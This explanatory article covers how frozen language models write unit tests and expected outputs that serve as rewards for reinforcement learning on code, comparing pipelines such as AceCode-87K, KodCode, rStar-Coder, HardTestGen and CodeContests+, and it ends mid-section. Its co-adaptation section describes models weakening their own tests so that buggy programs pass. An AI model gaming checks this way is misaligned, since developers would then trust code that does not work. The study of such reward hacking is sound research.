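# Unit tests written in advance by a fixed model as the reward for code reinforcement learning

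## Unit tests as a training reward, and what it means to fix them in advance

Reinforcement learning on code trains a language model to program. The model writes programs, a computer runs them against unit tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the ones that passed. A unit test is a small automatic check that runs a piece of code on an input and compares the result with the expected output, which is the answer a correct program must give.

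Programmers have long written unit tests by hand. Training requires tests for thousands of problems, so developers increasingly have a language model write them. In one version, a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) writes all the tests before training starts. The tests then stay the same for the whole run, while the model being trained keeps changing.

### One training step

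At each training step, the model being trained, called the policy, receives a batch of programming problems and writes several programs for each one. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, used 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, and trained for 768 steps. Each program runs on the tests for its problem in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no harm. A reward function then turns each program's passes and failures into one number.

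The next job is to turn those numbers into a change in the policy. A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each program only with the other programs for the same problem. If the rewards in the group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a program with reward r gets the advantage

A = (r − μ) / (σ + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update raises the probability of programs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect. In GRPO the group's own average does that work.

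Suppose 4 of the 16 programs earn a reward of 1 and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that problem on that step. A problem can therefore be wasted because its tests are too easy, as well as because the problem is too hard.

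### All-or-nothing and pass-rate rewards

The simplest reward is 1 for a program that passes every test and 0 for any other. *RefineRL* (2026), a paper on training models for competitive programming, describes this all-or-nothing reward as the standard one. On hard problems, however, all 16 rewards are often zero. The pass-rate reward gives partial credit, so a program that passes 7 tests out of 10 earns 0.7. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) already included a reward that rose in proportion to the tests passed, from −0.3 for none to 1 for all. *RefineRL* uses a stricter variant that takes the fraction of tests passed before the first failure and squares it, so a program that first fails on the sixth of ten tests earns 0.25.

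Partial credit gives the policy something to learn from more often, but it does not reliably produce a better model. Li and colleagues trained the same models with an all-or-nothing reward and with a pass-rate reward. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model trained with GRPO solved 40.6% of test problems at the first attempt under the all-or-nothing reward and 40.9% under the pass-rate reward. Given 16 attempts, it solved 57.6% and 55.6%, respectively. A smaller Qwen model solved about two percentage points more at the first attempt under the all-or-nothing reward.

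One of their cases suggests why. The task was to compute, for each cell of a grid, the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. One program multiplied the whole grid into a single enormous integer and divided each cell back out. It passed 84% of the tests and then ran out of time. Another program was close to the right method but had a bug, and it scored lower. The update therefore pushed the policy toward the first program, whose method was a dead end. Li and colleagues had a language model sort faulty programs into fixable ones and dead ends, and found roughly 318 problems where the policy had produced both. In 116 of them, the highest-scoring dead end passed more tests than the highest-scoring fixable program.

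The mix of easy and hard tests also matters. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a training set on which most tests were easy for the policy. For 53% of the problems, more than nine tests in ten had a pass rate above 80% before training began. Under a plain pass-rate reward, a program can beat its group's average mainly by passing easy tests, and progress on the few hard ones adds little to the reward. The choice of tests therefore affects both whether a bug is caught and, under this reward, how much credit goes to near-correct programs, meaning faulty programs that pass some tests and fail others.

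### Good and bad tests for one small function

For example, a problem might ask for a function that takes a list of numbers and a limit, and returns how many of the numbers are at most the limit. A correct program compares each number with the limit using ≤. An easy mistake is to use <, which leaves out numbers equal to the limit. Here are three possible suites (sets of tests) for this problem.

| Suite | Tests (list, limit → expected output) | Correct program (≤) | Wrong program (<) |
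|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong expected output | [3, 5, 7], 5 → 1 | fails | passes |
| Too weak | [3, 5, 7], 6 → 2; [ ], 4 → 0 | passes | passes |
| Good | [3, 5, 7], 5 → 2; [5, 5], 5 → 2; [8, 9], 5 → 0 | passes | fails |

A false positive is a wrong program that passes the suite. The weak suite produces one because neither of its lists contains the limit, the only place where the two programs differ. A false negative is a correct program that fails the suite. The suite with the wrong expected output produces both at once, which is the worst case for training because the faulty programs get the positive advantage and the update reinforces the bug.

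A test can also have an invalid input. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for an ordering of the points in a directed graph that follows its edges, and guarantees that the graph has no cycles. If a test's graph does contain a cycle, no right answer exists, and a correct program may behave arbitrarily. Many pipelines therefore include an input validator, a program that checks whether a test input obeys the constraints in the problem statement.

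Two rates describe how well a suite separates right from wrong, and *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, defines them as follows:

- True positive rate (TPR) = correct programs that the suite accepts / all correct programs
- True negative rate (TNR) = wrong programs that the suite rejects / all wrong programs

Suppose that 4 of the policy's 16 programs are correct and 12 are wrong, and that the suite accepts 3 of the correct ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The TPR is 75% and the TNR is 50%, but 6 of the 9 programs that earn the reward are wrong. The suite's precision, which is the share of accepted programs that are correct, is therefore a third. Precision depends on the policy as well as the suite, since a weak policy writes more wrong programs and the same tests then have more chances to accept one.

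Both rates also depend on which programs the researchers tested. *AetherCode* reports 100% on each for its own collection of solutions, but a wrong program outside that collection could still pass.

### Why good tests are scarce

Programming contests have clear problem statements and thorough tests written by experts, but *CodeContests+* explains that the sites that host them, such as Codeforces, LeetCode and AtCoder, do not publish those tests. Some tests are visible on Codeforces, but *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) notes that the site does not display a test in full once it exceeds roughly 400 characters, which hides the large inputs that expose slow programs. A developer could submit each program to the contest site and use its verdict as the reward, but this takes far too long for a training run that has to judge thousands of programs every few steps.

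Writing new tests by hand takes a lot of work, and the hard ones require insight into how programs fail. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the depth of the tree. Randomly generated trees are shallow, so the program is fast enough to pass on them. It times out only on a very long chain, where the depth equals the number of nodes. Thousands of random tests would probably miss this case, but someone who thinks of it can catch the flaw with one test.

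A language model writes tests much more cheaply than an expert. Having OpenAI's GPT-4o generate them cost He and colleagues an average of 23 US cents per problem. Writing tests can also be easier than writing the program, because a model can often work out the answer for one well-chosen input without having a general solution.

### Who writes the tests, and when

Once a model writes the tests, there are three ways to fit it into training.

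In the first approach, the policy writes its own tests. A single model alternates between two prompts, one for programs and one for tests, and training on both kinds of output updates the same weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a model this way in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, though they still score its programs with trusted tests from the dataset.

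The second arrangement trains a separate model to write tests alongside the policy. In *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the policy earns more when its programs pass, and the test writer earns more when they fail. Rewarding failures alone would favour tests with absurd expected outputs, so the test writer also earns reward for valid tests. The system runs a reference solution, a program the developers trust to be correct, to correct or discard faulty tests.

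In the third, a frozen model writes the tests once, before training. A filtering stage removes bad ones, and the survivors become a fixed suite that does not change during the run. He and colleagues worked in this way, with GPT-4o generating test inputs for a policy that started from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Human-written programs supplied the expected outputs. (A frozen model could also write fresh tests at every step. The weights would then be fixed but the suite would not.)

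The first two arrangements co-train the test writer, updating it during the policy's training. Unlike a fixed suite, a co-trained writer can respond to the policy's current mistakes, but it also introduces a risk.

### Co-adaptation

Suppose one model writes both the program and the tests for the counting function, and a test earns reward when the model's program passes it. The model writes the faulty program with <. One of the tests it samples includes the limit in the list and catches the bug, so it earns nothing. Another checks how many numbers in [1, 2] are at most 100, which the faulty program gets right, so that test earns full reward. GRPO then raises the probability of tests like the second one. After enough steps, the model writes tests that nearly any program passes, and both programs and tests earn high rewards even though the bug remains.

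In co-adaptation, a policy and test writer that are trained together come to raise each other's rewards without making the code more correct. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the drift toward trivial tests permissiveness collapse, and point out that a test which always passes earns the maximum pass-rate reward but gives no information about the program. *Code-A1* describes a stronger version, in which the model can read its own program while writing the tests and so can avoid tests that would expose its errors. Hiding the program from the test-writing prompt prevents this but makes the tests more generic.

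Models do not seem to write empty tests often without such an incentive. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests from a large Qwen model that had no training on them, and only 166 contained a bare assertion that true is true. This count misses other weak tests, such as the question about [1, 2] and 100, and the same analysis found a large group of tests that most programs passed. Still, the low count suggests that the reward causes most empty tests.

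Co-training does not inevitably lead to collapse. Nunez and Najafirad reward the test writer for a test only when better programs tend to pass it and worse ones tend to fail it, and they use trusted tests from outside the training loop to judge which programs are better. A fixed suite prevents the drift more simply, because the test writer receives no reward.

### Three meanings of "frozen"

A test-writing model that developers describe as frozen often differs from the policy in more than having fixed weights during training. It may also be stronger than the policy, and it may come from a different family, meaning another developer's line of models with other training data. Fixed weights rule out co-adaptation. A stronger writer should produce fewer wrong expected outputs and more tests that catch subtle bugs. A writer from a different family is less likely to misread a problem in the same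 way as the policy, though this is far from impossible. When GPT-4o writes tests for a Qwen policy, the writer has fixed weights and comes from a different family, so a good result cannot show which of the two mattered.

An experiment in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju, 2026) helps to separate them. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to read "at most n" as "less than n", the same mistake as in the counting function. The model then wrote tasks, each with a program, and trained on predicting the programs' outputs. In one version, the answer key came from running the model's own programs. The key repeated the misreading on all 431 checkable tasks in the first round of one run. After three rounds, the model answered correctly on at most 3% of attempts at questions where the misreading mattered. In another version, the original model,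 without the planted error, wrote the programs used for the key, and the fine-tuned model answered correctly on 23% to 58% of such attempts across four runs.

The helpful answer key came from a model of the same family and size that did not have the planted error. Fixed weights alone would not have been enough, since a frozen copy of the misreading model would have kept supplying the same wrong answers. The researchers call the result an upper bound because they knew in advance that the original model did not have the planted error, which developers of a real pipeline cannot know. The original model also made other mistakes. For tasks about "the k-th smallest" number, it sometimes counted from zero, which made 33 of 428 answers wrong in one round.

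A shared error is harder to notice in code writing, because the policy's program passes the tests if it contains the same mistake as the program that produced the expected outputs.

Unlike the other two properties, the test writer's strength relative to the policy can change during a run. The policy improves while the test writer stays fixed, so a writer that was clearly stronger at the first step may be weaker by the last.

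## Pipelines in which models write both the tests and the expected answers

The hard part of writing a test is usually working out the expected output. When a problem comes with a correct human-written program, running that program on the test's input produces the output. Most problems invented by a language model have no such program, so a model has to write the expected outputs too, and developers need another way to find the wrong ones.

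An early pipeline took its expected answers from existing code. In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) collected 100,000 Java functions from public GitHub repositories and generated unit tests for them with EvoSuite, a conventional tool that works by executing code. EvoSuite records what a function returns, so if the function has a bug, the buggy output becomes the expected answer. They chose Java because tests are easier to generate in a language that declares the type of every input. Their policy wrote Python, so they converted the tests and function headers to Python, but not the function bodies.

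They dropped functions with fewer than two tests and functions whose tests all expected the same result, which left 5,572 problems. The policy's starting model, with 300 million parameters, then wrote 100 programs for each problem, and they dropped any problem for which no program passed the tests. The remaining 2,229 problems supplied rewards for actor-critic training, an older method. The last filter removes problems with broken tests, but it also removes sound problems that the model cannot solve. The later pipelines have the same weakness.

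### AceCode-87K: imagined tests and one checking program

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built the dataset AceCode-87K from three public collections of Python code, keeping only the 124,006 entries that had a function or a class. Many of the original questions were too loosely worded to test, so the first step was to rewrite them.

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, received each seed question with its program, or just the program if the collection had no question. In a single reply, it wrote a new question in the style of LeetCode and about 20 tests. The prompt asked for questions that one function can answer without outside files or databases. Each test had to be a separate assertion with a constant input and a constant expected output, such as one checking that the counting function returns 2 for the list [3, 5, 7] and the limit 5. GPT-4o-mini predicted the expected outputs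 from its understanding of the question, without running any code. Zeng and colleagues say that it "imagines" the tests and report that many of the results were hallucinated.

Zeng and colleagues stopped using the seed program at this point because it answered the old question and might not fit the new one. They had a stronger coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one program for each new question, then ran it on that question's generated tests and deleted every test it failed. This is agreement filtering, which keeps a test only if a separately generated program gives the answer the test expects. They also dropped every question with fewer than five tests left, because such a question might be too ambiguous.

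The filter left 87,149 questions with 1.38 million tests. GPT-4o-mini had written roughly 2.26 million tests, about 18.3 per question, so the filter removed nearly 40% of them. The surviving questions kept an average of 15.9 tests, only two or three fewer than before. If the dropped questions had started with a typical number of tests, they account for about three quarters of the loss. This suggests that the checking program usually passed either nearly all of a question's tests or almost none. It could fail nearly all of them because it was wrong, or merely because its output format was different.

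### One question through the filter

Suppose that GPT-4o-mini writes a question asking for the second-largest distinct value in a list of positive whole numbers, or −1 if there is none. It imagines 18 tests. The checking program sorts the list and returns the second value from the top, or −1 if the list has fewer than two numbers. It ignores the word "distinct", so it goes wrong when the largest number appears twice. Five of the 18 tests look like this:

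| Input | Imagined answer | Right answer | Checking program's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 2 | kept |
| [7] | −1 | −1 | −1 | kept |
| [10, 40, 30, 20] | 20 | 30 | 30 | deleted |
| [5, 5, 3] | 3 | 3 | 5 | deleted |
| [4, 4] | 4 | −1 | 4 | kept |

The other 13 tests use lists without repeated numbers, and all the answers agree. Sixteen tests survive, so the question stays in the dataset.

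The filter correctly deletes the test with [10, 40, 30, 20]. It also deletes the test with [5, 5, 3], even though that test is correct and is the only one that exposes the checking program's bug. It keeps the test with [4, 4], which has a wrong expected output, because both models made the same mistake.

This suite rewards a policy more for a faulty program than for a correct one. Under an all-or-nothing reward, a correct program fails the [4, 4] test and gets 0, while a program that ignores "distinct" gets 1. A pass-rate reward narrows the gap, since the correct program gets 15/16, but the faulty one still scores higher. If GPT-4o-mini had not written the [4, 4] test, both programs would pass every test and get the same reward.

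The filter deletes every test that the checking program fails, so the checking program passes all the tests that remain. Zeng and colleagues argue that these tests are consistent with each other and describe the same implicit program. A consistent suite is better than a contradictory one, and the filtered tests produced a better reward model in their experiments. But on every tested input, the implicit program gives the same output as the checking program, even when that output is wrong.

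The rule about five tests works in a similar way. If a question asks for the position of the largest number, the expected answers might count from one and the checking model's program from zero. Every test then fails and the question is dropped, which is a good outcome for an ambiguous question. But a clear, difficult question with 18 correct tests is also dropped if the checking model cannot solve it. The filter compares the tests with only one program, so it cannot distinguish wrong tests from a wrong program.

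The choice of checker also affects which of the policy's mistakes the tests catch. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, from the same family as the checker. The checker's program is more likely to make typical Qwen mistakes and fail the correct tests that catch them, so those tests are more likely to be missing from the suite. The checker is much larger than the policies and should make fewer mistakes, but the suite is least likely to catch the mistakes they share.

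### KodCode: program and tests in one reply

For *KODCODE*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected questions in 12 groups, ranging from simple exercises to questions modelled on programming contests and Python library documentation. They removed near-duplicates, then asked GPT-4o to answer each remaining question and write unit tests to verify the answer.

The required format puts the program before the tests in the same reply, so GPT-4o writes the expected outputs with its own program in context. If the program is based on a misreading of the question, the tests probably will be too. Xu and colleagues call this procedure self-verification. It is a weaker check than AceCoder's because the program and the tests do not come from separate attempts at the question.

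The pipeline keeps a program and its tests only if the program passes all the tests and the tests reach 100% branch coverage, meaning they run every branch of the program. GPT-4o has up to ten attempts and rewrites both the program and the tests each time, because a wrong test kept from the first attempt would make every later correct program fail. The tests from a new attempt must also cover at least as many branches as those from earlier attempts, so that they don't become simpler.

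Increasing the number of attempts per question from one to five raised the share of questions with a passing program by more than 20 percentage points on average, and another five attempts added about 4 points. Ten attempts also give GPT-4o ten chances to produce a program and tests that agree, which counts as a success even if they agree because both contain the same mistake.

Xu and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-4o failed on all ten attempts, reasoning that they were probably flawed. The failure rate was 4% for the simplest exercises, 45% for questions based on library documentation, 51% for those modelled on Codeforces problems and 57% for those modelled on the CodeContests dataset. Some of the contest-style questions may well have been impossible to answer, but contest problems are also harder, and ten failures don't show whether a question is flawed or just too hard for GPT-4o.

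This left 279,000 verified triplets, each with a question, a program and a set of tests. A language model then rewrote questions as completion tasks, in which the policy is given a function header with a description and some examples and has to fill in the code. This added 168,000 triplets, for a total of 447,000. The new triplets reuse the old programs and tests, so the dataset has far fewer distinct test suites than questions. A suite has 7.5 tests on average, about half as many as in AceCode-87K.

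When Xu and colleagues ran the same procedure on questions with human-written tests, nearly all the surviving programs passed those tests. That is evidence that the programs are correct, but it does not measure how many wrong programs GPT-4o's own tests would catch.

### What branch coverage leaves out

A branch is one of the paths a program can take after a condition, such as the "yes" or "no" path after an if-statement. Tests reach 100% branch coverage when together they run every branch of the reference solution.

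If the reference solution is the correct version of the earlier counting function, a single test with the list [3, 7], the limit 5 and the expected output 1 runs both branches, because the program counts the 3 and skips the 7. Coverage is complete, but the faulty program with < also returns 1 and passes.

Coverage measures which parts of the reference solution the tests run, but not whether the inputs would distinguish that solution from a faulty one. It also excludes the branches in the policy's own programs. If the reference solution omits a special case, it has no branch for that case, so the tests can reach 100% coverage without checking it.

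The requirement is weakest for short programs. A diagram in the KodCode paper shows a one-line function that counts the ones in a number's binary form. The function has no branches, so any test that runs it gives full coverage. The diagram's three tests use the numbers 5, 7 and 15. A program that looks only at the last four binary digits passes all three but returns 0 instead of 1 for 16.

Tests can also reach full coverage without large inputs, so a program can be far too slow and still pass. *CODESCALER* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose models were trained on KodCode, describes branch coverage as only a proxy for test quality.

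### rStar-Coder: agreement among sixteen programs

*rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities, gets its expected outputs by running code. The project started with 37,754 contest problems written by human experts, each with a human-written solution. Given a problem and its solution, a language model wrote new problems that required similar skills, 1,565,632 in total. The new problems came without solutions, and some were unsolvable.

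The pipeline makes the inputs first. For each problem, GPT-4o writes a generator, which builds a random input of a requested size, and an input validator. According to an appendix, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote some of these programs. If a problem concerns a list of 2 to 100,000 numbers, for example, the generator takes a length and builds a list of that many random numbers. The validator then checks the list's length and the range of every number. The pipeline calls the generator with sizes 1 to 9, then with powers of ten up to 100,000, and keeps the inputs that pass the validator.

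A model can write a short program that produces 100,000 numbers much more easily than it can write out the numbers, so having it write such programs makes it practical to include the large inputs that expose slow solutions. When GPT-4o wrote inputs directly for a sample of 1,000 problems, none of the inputs was larger than 1,000, and most were 100 or smaller.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model by Alibaba's Qwen team, writes 16 programs for each problem, and all of them run on the same set of at least 50 inputs. If at least 60% of the programs (10 of 16) give identical outputs on the whole set, those outputs become the expected outputs. Otherwise the problem is dropped. For problems derived from Codeforces problems with a difficulty rating above 1600, the threshold is 40% (7 of 16). Because 7 is less than half of 16, two groups of programs with different outputs could both reach this threshold.

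The paper calls this mutual verification. It assumes that correct programs all give the same answers, while wrong ones tend to fail in different ways. Agreement on 50 varied inputs is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but it can come from a shared misreading, because one model writes all 16 programs from the same problem statement. If ten of them implement the same misreading, their wrong outputs become the expected answers.

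The researchers tested mutual verification on 64 of the expert-written problems, comparing its outputs with those of the human solutions. It gave the right output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. That figure is probably much too low for the simpler questions in AceCode-87K, because it comes from contest problems and a prompt that asked for large inputs as well as small ones. Mutual verification may do worse on machine-written problems, which are more likely to be ambiguous than these problems, which experts had written and contestants had used.

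Of the new problems, 380,560 survived, about 24%. Difficulty explains only part of the loss, since about 34% of the problems derived from the USA Computing Olympiad survived, against 7% of those derived from LeetCode, which are generally easier. According to the paper, the pipeline cannot handle problem statements whose constraints are only implied.

Zhu and colleagues consider this pipeline more robust than KodCode's, but argue that it tends to lose the hardest inputs, because the programs are least likely to agree on them. In their example, a problem about arranging flowers, a number n can be anything from 3 to 30, but the suite contains only the values 3 to 9. A program that explores every possible arrangement passes, because for n = 9 it has at most about 33,000 paths to follow. For n = 30 it would have around 10^17, too many for the program to finish in a practical amount of time.

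Zhu and colleagues think the larger values are probably missing because the programs did not agree on the outputs. A simpler explanation for most of the gap is the list of input sizes, which after 9 contains only 10, 100 and higher powers of ten. If the pipeline used the published list here, it never tried any value from 11 to 30, and disagreement could explain only why 10 is missing. The cause matters to anyone fixing the problem, because adding sizes is much easier than getting programs to agree on hard inputs.

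### How the three pipelines differ

| | AceCode-87K | KodCode | rStar-Coder (new problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of inputs | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | generators, mostly by GPT-4o |
| Source of expected outputs | GPT-4o-mini's prediction | GPT-4o's prediction | running programs by QwQ-32B |
| Check | one program by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | the program in the same reply | agreement among 16 programs by QwQ-32B |
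| Relation of answer writer and checker | different families | same model, same reply | same model, separate replies |
| What a failed check removes | the test, or the question if fewer than five tests remain | the attempt, or the question after ten | the whole problem |
| Left after filtering | 87,149 of 124,006 questions | 279,000 questions, before rewriting | 380,560 of 1,565,632 problems |

AceCode-87K is the only one of the three in which a model from another family checks the answers, but it keeps or discards each test based on a single Qwen program. rStar-Coder uses sixteen programs for each new problem and takes its answers from running them, but one model writes all sixteen. A pipeline could combine the two approaches by having programs from several model families vote on each answer. None of the three did this, and rStar-Coder's method already takes a lot of compute. Its programs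 for new problems come to about 25 million, each with a long chain of reasoning, whereas AceCode-87K needed one short program per question.

The policy's model family also matters. Xu and colleagues used KodCode's tests to train Qwen models, so the test writer and the policy came from different developers. The rStar-Coder paper used its data only for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate finished solutions. Zhu and colleagues later used rStar-Coder's tests as a reward for Qwen3 models, which are from the same family as the model that produced the expected outputs.

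The filters also harm the datasets in different ways. AceCoder's filter removes individual tests, so a question can stay in the dataset without its most demanding tests. KodCode's filter never removes individual tests from a suite, and neither does rStar-Coder's as the paper describes it, since agreement has to hold across all the inputs. Those two pipelines can therefore drop an entire question because of a disagreement over one difficult input.

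All three datasets therefore lean toward questions that the checking model could already solve. This matters little for a small policy that starts out much weaker than the checker. But if the policy becomes about as strong as the checker during training, few questions will still be too hard for it, and a larger share of what it can still learn from the reward will come from the checker's mistakes.

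## Pipelines that take expected answers from human solutions

Programming contests have produced thousands of problems with human-written solutions that contest judges accepted. For these problems, a model only has to write the test inputs, because an accepted solution can produce the expected outputs.

Taking expected outputs from human solutions changes the mistakes that a frozen test writer can make. In the earlier question about the second-largest distinct value, a correct human program would have returned −1 for [4, 4], where both models answered 4. A model that ignores "distinct" may still leave out lists with repeated numbers, so the tests miss a bug, but the expected outputs can't reflect its misreading. The main remaining danger is an invalid input, which has no correct output.

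### Why models write generators

Most pipelines of this kind, including rStar-Coder, have a model write programs that generate the large inputs. CodeContests+ points out that a model cannot type out a graph with a million vertices.

A generator can also satisfy constraints that random numbers would almost never meet. In the prompt for their pipeline, HardTestGen, He and colleagues include a problem in which the solver must recover an ordering of the numbers 1 to n from a list of sums. The sum for each position is the total of all earlier numbers that are smaller than the one at that position, so the ordering 2, 1, 3 gives the sums 0, 0, 3. A random list of sums would hardly ever match a real ordering, so the prompt has the model shuffle the numbers first and then compute the sums.

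### HardTestGen's four kinds of input

GPT-4o receives the problem, a correct human program and an input validator, and then produces inputs of these kinds:

| Kind | How the pipeline makes it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | GPT-4o types small inputs similar to the examples in the problem | 10 |
| Range-based | A function returns a random input within the problem's limits | 20 |
| Stratified | One function for each category of output, such as "Yes" and "No" | 10 per category |
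| Hacking | One function for each situation in which a flawed program would fail | 10 per situation |

The pipeline uses stratified inputs instead of range-based ones when random inputs would nearly always lead to the same answer. In one problem, a program receives two numbers, n and m, of at most 500 million, and must print how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn n into m, or −1 if this is impossible. For random pairs the answer is almost always −1, so a program that always prints −1 would probably pass. GPT-4o therefore wrote one function that starts from n and multiplies, and another that picks an m that is not a multiple of n. The first function, as printed in the paper, stops multiplying only after m has passed the limit, so most of its inputs are invalid and the pipeline relies on the validator to remove them.

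For hacking inputs, GPT-4o first describes flawed programs, such as a brute-force search. It then lists situations that would break them and writes a function for each situation. In the multiplication problem, it paired an n of at most 5 with an m above 400 million to slow down programs that try every sequence of multiplications.

The hacking inputs also catch a bug they were not designed for. Suppose a program checks that m is a multiple of n and divides all the 2s and 3s out of m/n, but doesn't check whether another factor is left. For n = 1 and m = 5, it prints 0 instead of −1. None of the direct or stratified inputs in the paper expose this mistake, because m is not a multiple of n in any of their impossible cases. The hacking inputs expose it whenever n divides m.

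This example is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o finds such inputs without help, because the prompt contains the same problem and suggests the same hacking input. A problem from the contest site AtCoder is better evidence. A player starts on any square in a row of up to 100,000 squares of different heights and moves right as long as the next square is not higher. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters wrote a program that tries every starting square. With random heights, most walks end after a step or two, so the program is fast enough. GPT-4o wrote three hacking functions for this problem, which generate heights that fall steadily, rise steadily or alternate. The program needs about 5 billion steps on the falling heights, and it timed out.

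The gap is just as large in the earlier problem about the distances from every node of a tree to its root. In a typical random tree with 100,000 nodes, a node is on average about 12 edges from the root, so the naive program adds up roughly 1.2 million edge lengths. In a chain of the same size, the average distance is about 50,000 edges, so the program adds up about 5 billion edge lengths.

### Keeping invalid inputs out

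GPT-4o also writes HardTestGen's input validators. The prompt requires them to check the conditions that contest problems often describe as "guaranteed" too, but lets GPT-4o skip any constraint that would take too long or need complicated code to check. In the problem about the hidden ordering, the prompt tells GPT-4o not to check whether the sums match a real ordering, because a generator that works backwards will produce matching sums anyway. That is reasonable for inputs from such a generator, but the inputs that GPT-4o types itself also skip this check.

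CodeContests+ uses validators to correct the generators as well as to filter their inputs. One model, the generator agent, reads the problem, identifies mistakes contestants might make and writes a generator. Another, the validator agent, writes a validator that reports which constraint an input violates and, where possible, on which line. The generator agent uses these reports to revise its program until all the inputs pass. When Wang and colleagues ran their validators on the original CodeContests dataset, only 67% of the tests passed. The developers of that dataset had made most of its tests by randomly altering existing inputs.

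The validator can be wrong too, so the pipeline runs it on the sample inputs in the problem statement. If the validator rejects any of them, the validator agent has to fix it. Sample inputs are always valid, so this check catches validators that are too strict but not ones that overlook a constraint. Wang and colleagues say they have no automatic way to catch the latter.

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-CodeTest*, check inputs by running trusted solutions instead of a validator program. They require at least two solutions per problem and keep an input only if the solutions give the same output within the time and memory limits. For example, if a problem asks for an ordering of a graph and the graph wrongly contains a cycle, the solutions may well print different outputs, and the input is dropped. A model writes separate generators for 80 ordinary inputs and 20 corner cases per problem,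 and can use error messages to revise them for up to three rounds. The dataset has 27,965 problems with an average of 86 tests each.

This method doesn't need a model to list the constraints correctly, but two solutions can agree on an invalid input. For example, both may handle a list one number longer than the problem allows, while another correct program crashes because it reserved space for exactly the permitted length. HardTestGen uses both a validator and agreement between human programs, which should catch more invalid inputs than either check alone.

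### Computing and comparing the outputs

HardTestGen runs up to eight human programs for each problem, starting with those from the most reliable sources. If two of them agree on more than 90% of the inputs, their shared outputs become the expected outputs. rStar-Coder requires more agreement, with ten matching programs out of sixteen, but its programs all come from a model. Different people wrote HardTestGen's programs, and many had already passed a contest's hidden tests, so two of them are less likely to share a misreading than two programs by the same model.

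Some of the human programs were wrong. He et al. tried to make tests for about 32,500 problems and succeeded for 26,600 (82%). For 6.6% of the problems, every supposedly correct program was wrong. For another 5.9%, the agreement check removed all the outputs, and 3.7% were left with no valid inputs.

A single expected output is also not enough when a problem has several right answers, as about a quarter of Codeforces problems do. One such problem asks for two different numbers in a given range, one of which divides the other. For the range 1 to 10, both "2 4" and "3 9" are correct, so comparing a program's output with a stored answer would reject correct programs. These problems need a checker, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable. Here, the checker only has to confirm that both numbers are in the range, that they differ and that one divides the other.

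Models also write the checkers in these pipelines, so mistakes in the checkers can affect the reward too. In CodeContests+, a checker agent chooses from eight ready-made checkers or writes its own, and the pipeline tests the result on the sample output from the problem statement. As with the validators, this test finds only one kind of error, because it can show that a checker rejects a correct answer but not that it accepts a wrong one.

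Fu and colleagues had a model write checkers for 700 problems that needed one, then had a model review and repair them. They counted a checker as valid if it passed more than 95 of 100 tests. Review and repair raised the number of valid checkers from 334 to 426, which left 274 problems without one. Human solutions make the expected outputs more reliable, but on problems that need a checker, the reward can't be more accurate than the checker.

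### Generators that can run again

The generators in CodeContests+ take options, so one program can produce many kinds of input. In one problem, a garden is a grid with a number of flowers in each square, and the task is to connect a few important squares with concrete while destroying as few flowers as possible. The generator takes the height and width of the grid, the number of important squares and a layout, such as "corners", "line" or "block". The generator agent also writes about 20 commands that run the generator with different settings. One command produces a 10-by-20 grid with seven important squares, filling the corners first.

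If a generator uses random numbers, the pipeline computes their seed from the text of the command, so the same command gives the same input on any computer. Adding a meaningless label to the end of the command changes the seed and can produce a new input with the same settings. Wang and colleagues released five versions of the dataset, made by running every command once, twice, and so on up to five times. The smallest has an average of 25 tests per problem and the largest has 98. Each extra run adds an average of only 18 or 19 tests per problem, presumably because some commands give the same input whatever the seed is.

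The tests can therefore change during training even if the model that writes them is frozen. A developer could draw new inputs at every training step by changing the seeds, then run a trusted solution to get the expected outputs. The policy would have less chance to benefit from quirks in one set of inputs, and the test writer would not have to write anything new.

But new seeds only produce more inputs of the kinds that the commands already describe. If no command for a tree problem specifies a chain, changing the seed will not in practice produce a long chain. The generators also cannot respond to new kinds of mistakes by the policy.

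### Aiming tests at actual faulty programs

HardTestGen's hacking inputs are meant to make flawed programs fail, but GPT-4o only describes those programs. Other pipelines run actual faulty programs to find inputs that make them fail.

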